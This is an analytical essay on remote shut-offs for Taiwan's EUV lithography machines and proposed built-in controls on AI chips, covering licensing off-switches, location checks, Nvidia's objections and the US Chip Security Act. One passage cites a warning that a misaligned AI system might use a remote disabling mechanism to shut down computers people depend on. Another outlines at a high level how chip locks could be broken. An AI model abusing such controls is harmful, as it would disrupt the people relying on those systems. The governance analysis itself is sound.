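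The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, arguing that even destroying the fabs would not deter Beijing, which wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. It reasons that if China invades, it will already have accepted the economic cost. The article is probably right about the motive, but it does not follow that China's potential losses are irrelevant. As McKinney and Harris point out, China's leaders have put up with the status quo for decades and have other goals, such as economic growth, that a war would endanger. McKinney and Harris did not expect the loss of TSMC to be enough to deter an invasion by itself either. They wanted to combine it with sanctions, armed resistance and the prospect of Japan or South Korea acquiring nuclear weapons.

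Talking about such threats also makes Taiwanese people trust the US less and may make them less willing to fight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. In 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". A reversible shut-off is a much weaker basis for that accusation, though Beijing has complained about that idea too.

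### A third of the world's machines

A rough calculation shows how much a shutdown would stop. Baazil and Koc counted more than 100 EUV machines in Taiwan in 2025, and ASML reported 314 in operation worldwide in June 2026:

100 / 314 ≈ 0.32

So a shutdown would idle at least about a third of the world's EUV machines. The share could be higher because "more than 100" could mean well over 100, and the count for Taiwan is older than the count for the world. If TSMC still owned 56% of installed machines in June 2026, as it did in 2024, it would have had about 176 of the 314, though some of those are in the US. Taiwan's share is therefore probably between a third and a half.

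The loss of chips would be much greater than the share of machines suggests. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including those for AI, according to Baazil and Koc and to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Many of the EUV machines elsewhere make memory chips, and their owners could not quickly switch to making TSMC's products.

However, most of this loss would come from the war, not the shut-off. If an occupied fab would have run for another three months, the shut-off would deprive the world of at most what the occupier would have made and been willing to export in that time. A shut-off triggered by a false alarm would stop all of TSMC's output until the machines were running again, a loss of about 35 million advanced chips a week at Baazil and Koc's rate.

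## What the report shows about remote controls on AI hardware

Shutting down Taiwan's EUV machines would cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, but every chip already in a data centre would keep running. Stopping those chips would require a control built into them, which several groups of researchers have proposed. The ASML report offers only modest support for these proposals. It suggests that customers will buy vital equipment that the supplier can switch off, but an EUV machine depends on its maker in ways that an AI chip does not.

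### Why Taiwan's fabs matter to AI

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes nearly all of their main processors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes, puts TSMC's share at around 90%. It estimates that only two or three plants can run the five-nanometre process used for most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) still described TSMC as the maker of almost all advanced processors.

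An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC also has no rival of comparable scale in advanced packaging, the step that joins this memory to the processor. Another chipmaker that learned to make Nvidia's processors would probably still need TSMC to package them.

These figures cover all of TSMC, including its EUV machines in the US, so Taiwan's own share must be somewhat lower.

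### New chips and installed chips

Stopping EUV machines would halt production of new chips, but the owners of chips already in data centres could go on using them to train and run AI models for years.

The effect on AI would therefore build up gradually. As an illustration, suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every year and that Taiwan supplies 90% of the additions. In a normal year, one unit of computing power would grow to two. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, it would grow only to

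1 + (0.1 × 1) = 1.1

which is 55% of the normal figure. After a second year the world would have 1.3 units instead of 4, or about a third. AI companies would have far less computing power than they had planned for, but no less than on the day the fabs stopped.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the shutdown of fabs separately from built-in controls on new chips, and suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has closed. Governments could close fabs and confirm the closure without a remote shut-off, because there are only a handful of advanced fabs and a government can order the ones on its territory to close. A remote shut-off is useful only when whoever holds the fab would ignore the order, as an invader would.

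A control built into AI chips could stop chips already in use, but only those manufactured with it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes one such control, acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace existing hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the controls and another four years for them to spread. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

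### The argument from precedent

No paper, policy report or forum post appears to have used the ASML story to argue for controls on AI chips. The argument is easy to reconstruct, though:

1. ASML can disable EUV machines that it has sold abroad.
2. Chipmakers buy the machines anyway.
3. So a supplier can keep the power to disable strategic equipment without losing its customers.
4. AI chips are strategic equipment too, so they could carry a similar control and still sell.

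Advocates of chip controls have cited more familiar precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI chips need periodic authorisation to keep working, and compares this to remotely disabling a lost or stolen iPhone. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells chips with some features locked until the customer pays. Nvidia rejects the phone comparison because phone owners choose the feature and control it themselves. The reported ASML shut-off would be a better precedent in that respect because the supplier controls it, and the equipment is also far more important than a phone.

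The argument is still weak. The evidence for its first step supports only an ordinary remote stop through ASML's service tools. The second step is true but doesn't show much, because chipmakers that object have no other supplier, while Nvidia's customers have alternatives, even if worse ones. TSMC had also been using EUV machines for five years before Bloomberg's article appeared, and nobody outside the companies knows what TSMC had agreed to.

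TSMC may want its machines to stop if China invades, but a data centre owner has no similar reason to want a lock on its chips. The owner might find a lock worth accepting if the alternative were an export ban, but ASML's customers never had to make a bargain like that with the US government.

### What the built-in controls would do

Researchers call these controls hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning features of a chip or its firmware that report, limit or stop its use in line with a rule. Most would not stop anything. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe four:

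- verifying how a developer trained or used an AI model, for instance how much computing power went into it;
- verifying which chips are connected to one another, and possibly limiting the number;
- verifying where a chip is;
- offline licensing, which lets a chip work only while it has a valid licence.

Ansari counts 20 mechanisms, including some that need no change to the chip, and rates how close each is to use. Location checks by software are among the nearer ones. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

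d ≤ c × t / 2

where d is the distance from the server to the chip, c is the speed of light and t is the time between question and answer. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in mainland China. An estimate that Ansari cites puts the cost of a system with several dozen servers at under $1 million over several years. But a smuggler can simply leave the chip offline. The missing reply would tell officials that something was wrong, and the chip would go on working.

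In the most detailed off-switch design, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls some circuitry that the chip needs. Every block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. To renew it, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the block checks the signature before topping up the allowance. Because the number is new each time, an old licence won't work again. When the allowance reaches zero, the block introduces faults into the circuitry it controls, and the chip becomes useless.

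Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari suspects that each block would need more once designers add protection against physical attacks.

Ansari lists remote disablement separately from off-switches. An off-switch is the circuitry that can disable a chip, and remote disablement is an outside authority's continuing use of that circuitry. For example, the authority might refuse to renew the licence of a chip found in the wrong country. Ansari thinks both need more research, but remote disablement also faces a political obstacle, because many states would not accept another country being able to turn off their chips.

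Bloomberg's sources described ASML forcing a machine to stop, which an occupier might prevent by disconnecting it. A chip that needs regular licences that expire is different, because disconnecting it would only make it stop sooner.

### How chips differ from EUV machines

A control on AI chips has to work automatically and on a very large scale. ASML, by contrast, has only about 300 EUV machines to track. Customers cannot easily move them, and ASML could check on them all by telephone if it had to. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers typically train the leading AI models on large clusters, giving more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example. That is over 300 times the number of EUV machines in the world. Chips are also easy to move. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips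 into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The more important difference is that an EUV machine soon needs parts and engineers from ASML, while a chip can run for years without maintenance. ASML would therefore have power over its machines even without a remote shut-off. A chip's maker can withhold only something the chip was designed to require, and the lock that enforces that requirement has to resist tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time.

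How strong the lock must be depends on who owns the chip. Ansari thinks that existing techniques, such as firmware that only the maker can sign, could in principle stop companies that want to dodge the rules. A well-funded group could use commercial tools to attack the chip, for example by working out its secrets from its power use or disturbing its voltage while it checks a licence. A state could open the chip and rewire it with an ion beam, but doing that to thousands of chips would be far too expensive. The greater danger from a state is that it might tamper with the design or manufacture, which would put the same hidden flaw in every chip.

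Ansari concludes that a lock can be breakable as long as cheating costs companies more than compliance and a state that breaks it leaves evidence. This is a sensible standard for a treaty with inspectors, but it would be of little use after an invasion, when China would have no reason to let them in. If China held TSMC's fabs, it would also control the place where tampering with manufacture is easiest.

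The two kinds of control also have different origins. ASML has access to its machines because its customers want the service it provides, whereas a government that required locks on chips would impose them for its own purposes. The difference is a matter of degree, since the Dutch and US governments already influence what ASML may sell and repair. But ASML has a strong reason not to abuse its position, because TSMC is its largest EUV customer and each company can hurt the other. A small country buying Nvidia's chips would have no such leverage over the US government.

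### Misuse, theft and political leverage

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published three months before Bloomberg's article, warned that criminals, hostile states or even a misaligned AI system might use a remote disabling mechanism to shut down computers that other people depend on. It concluded that these controls, if desirable at all, should cover only a narrow set of cases, such as those where speed is particularly valuable.

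The harm from a stolen command or signing key depends on the design. If chips stop on command, a thief who obtains the command can stop them all. If chips need regular licences, a thief with the signing key can only keep them running, which would defeat the control but leave data centres open. An attacker could still disable the office that issues the licences and wait for existing ones to run out. Longer licences would leave more time for repairs, but they would also give a rule-breaker more time to finish whatever the licence was meant to prevent.

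One common reply is to share the power among several governments. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that chips could require approval from several independent bodies, and Ansari describes a proposal that would require approval from either all of a group of governments or a majority of them. If every government has to approve a licence, each has its own kill switch, because it can stop the chips by refusing. Majority approval avoids this, though a majority could still use the power against one member.

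States would have good reason to worry about remote controls on AI hardware. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025) gives the example of Ukraine, which depended on a technology controlled by Elon Musk and had less freedom to act when he denied it access. Ansari points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with the consent of its members and cannot turn off their nuclear plants.

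Supporters answer that export bans may be worse for the buyer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls built-in controls a more sophisticated tool than a "blunt embargo". O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the US could locate and deactivate smuggled chips, it might not need to extend its export bans to the countries that smugglers pass through. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that location checks alone would let American companies export more.

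This answer is persuasive for a country that would otherwise get no chips, but much less so for one that can already buy them freely and would give up some independence for nothing. Locking most of the world's AI chips would require both kinds of country to take part.

### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber called such features a gift to hackers and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. His historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own use. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

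PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* recounts that American lawmakers had proposed tracking Nvidia's chips, and that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor. Nvidia denied that they did. It wanted to sell to China, so it had a commercial reason to oppose kill switches. But the summons also supports its point about trust, because suspicion alone was enough to cause trouble.

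Part of the statement does not apply to the proposals it was meant to answer. Reber wrote that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, which is fair, but a licensing system that every buyer knew about would not be secret. The Clipper Chip is a better argument against the proposals, because the government announced it openly and people still distrusted it.

Nvidia has since become more willing to track chips. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that they could do it but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review.

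On 30 November 2026, the day before three days of congressional hearings, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US government auditors. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about as many as one large training cluster. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement does not contradict the 2025 statement, because Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify chips, not to disable them. But the statement had praised software that works with the user's "knowledge and consent", and making the tool compulsory weakens that consent.

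### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require some way of detecting smuggled chips, and location checks are now only one option. Its main requirement is for verification, not for a way to disable chips.

The bill was stricter when lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. It would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before export, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The Senate version allowed 180 days for this and provided for stronger protections later, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches. By July, a House Rules Committee draft (2025) offered a choice of audits, certifications by American companies, timed location checks or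 other methods.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the bill history on wtfvote.us records a vote of 42 to 0.

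*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would require exported chips, within a year of the bill becoming law, to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a company could move evidence off-site before the inspectors arrived. That is a weakness if Commerce relies on inspections alone.

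The bill is now close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the annual defence bill along with two other chip bills. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval needed. Faisal expected the final text within days and described the bill's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. One of the other two bills is the MATCH Act, which negotiators have softened so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them.

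Under the Chip Security Act as described so far, officials would be more likely to notice a missing chip and could punish the seller or refuse further exports, but the chip would still work in China.
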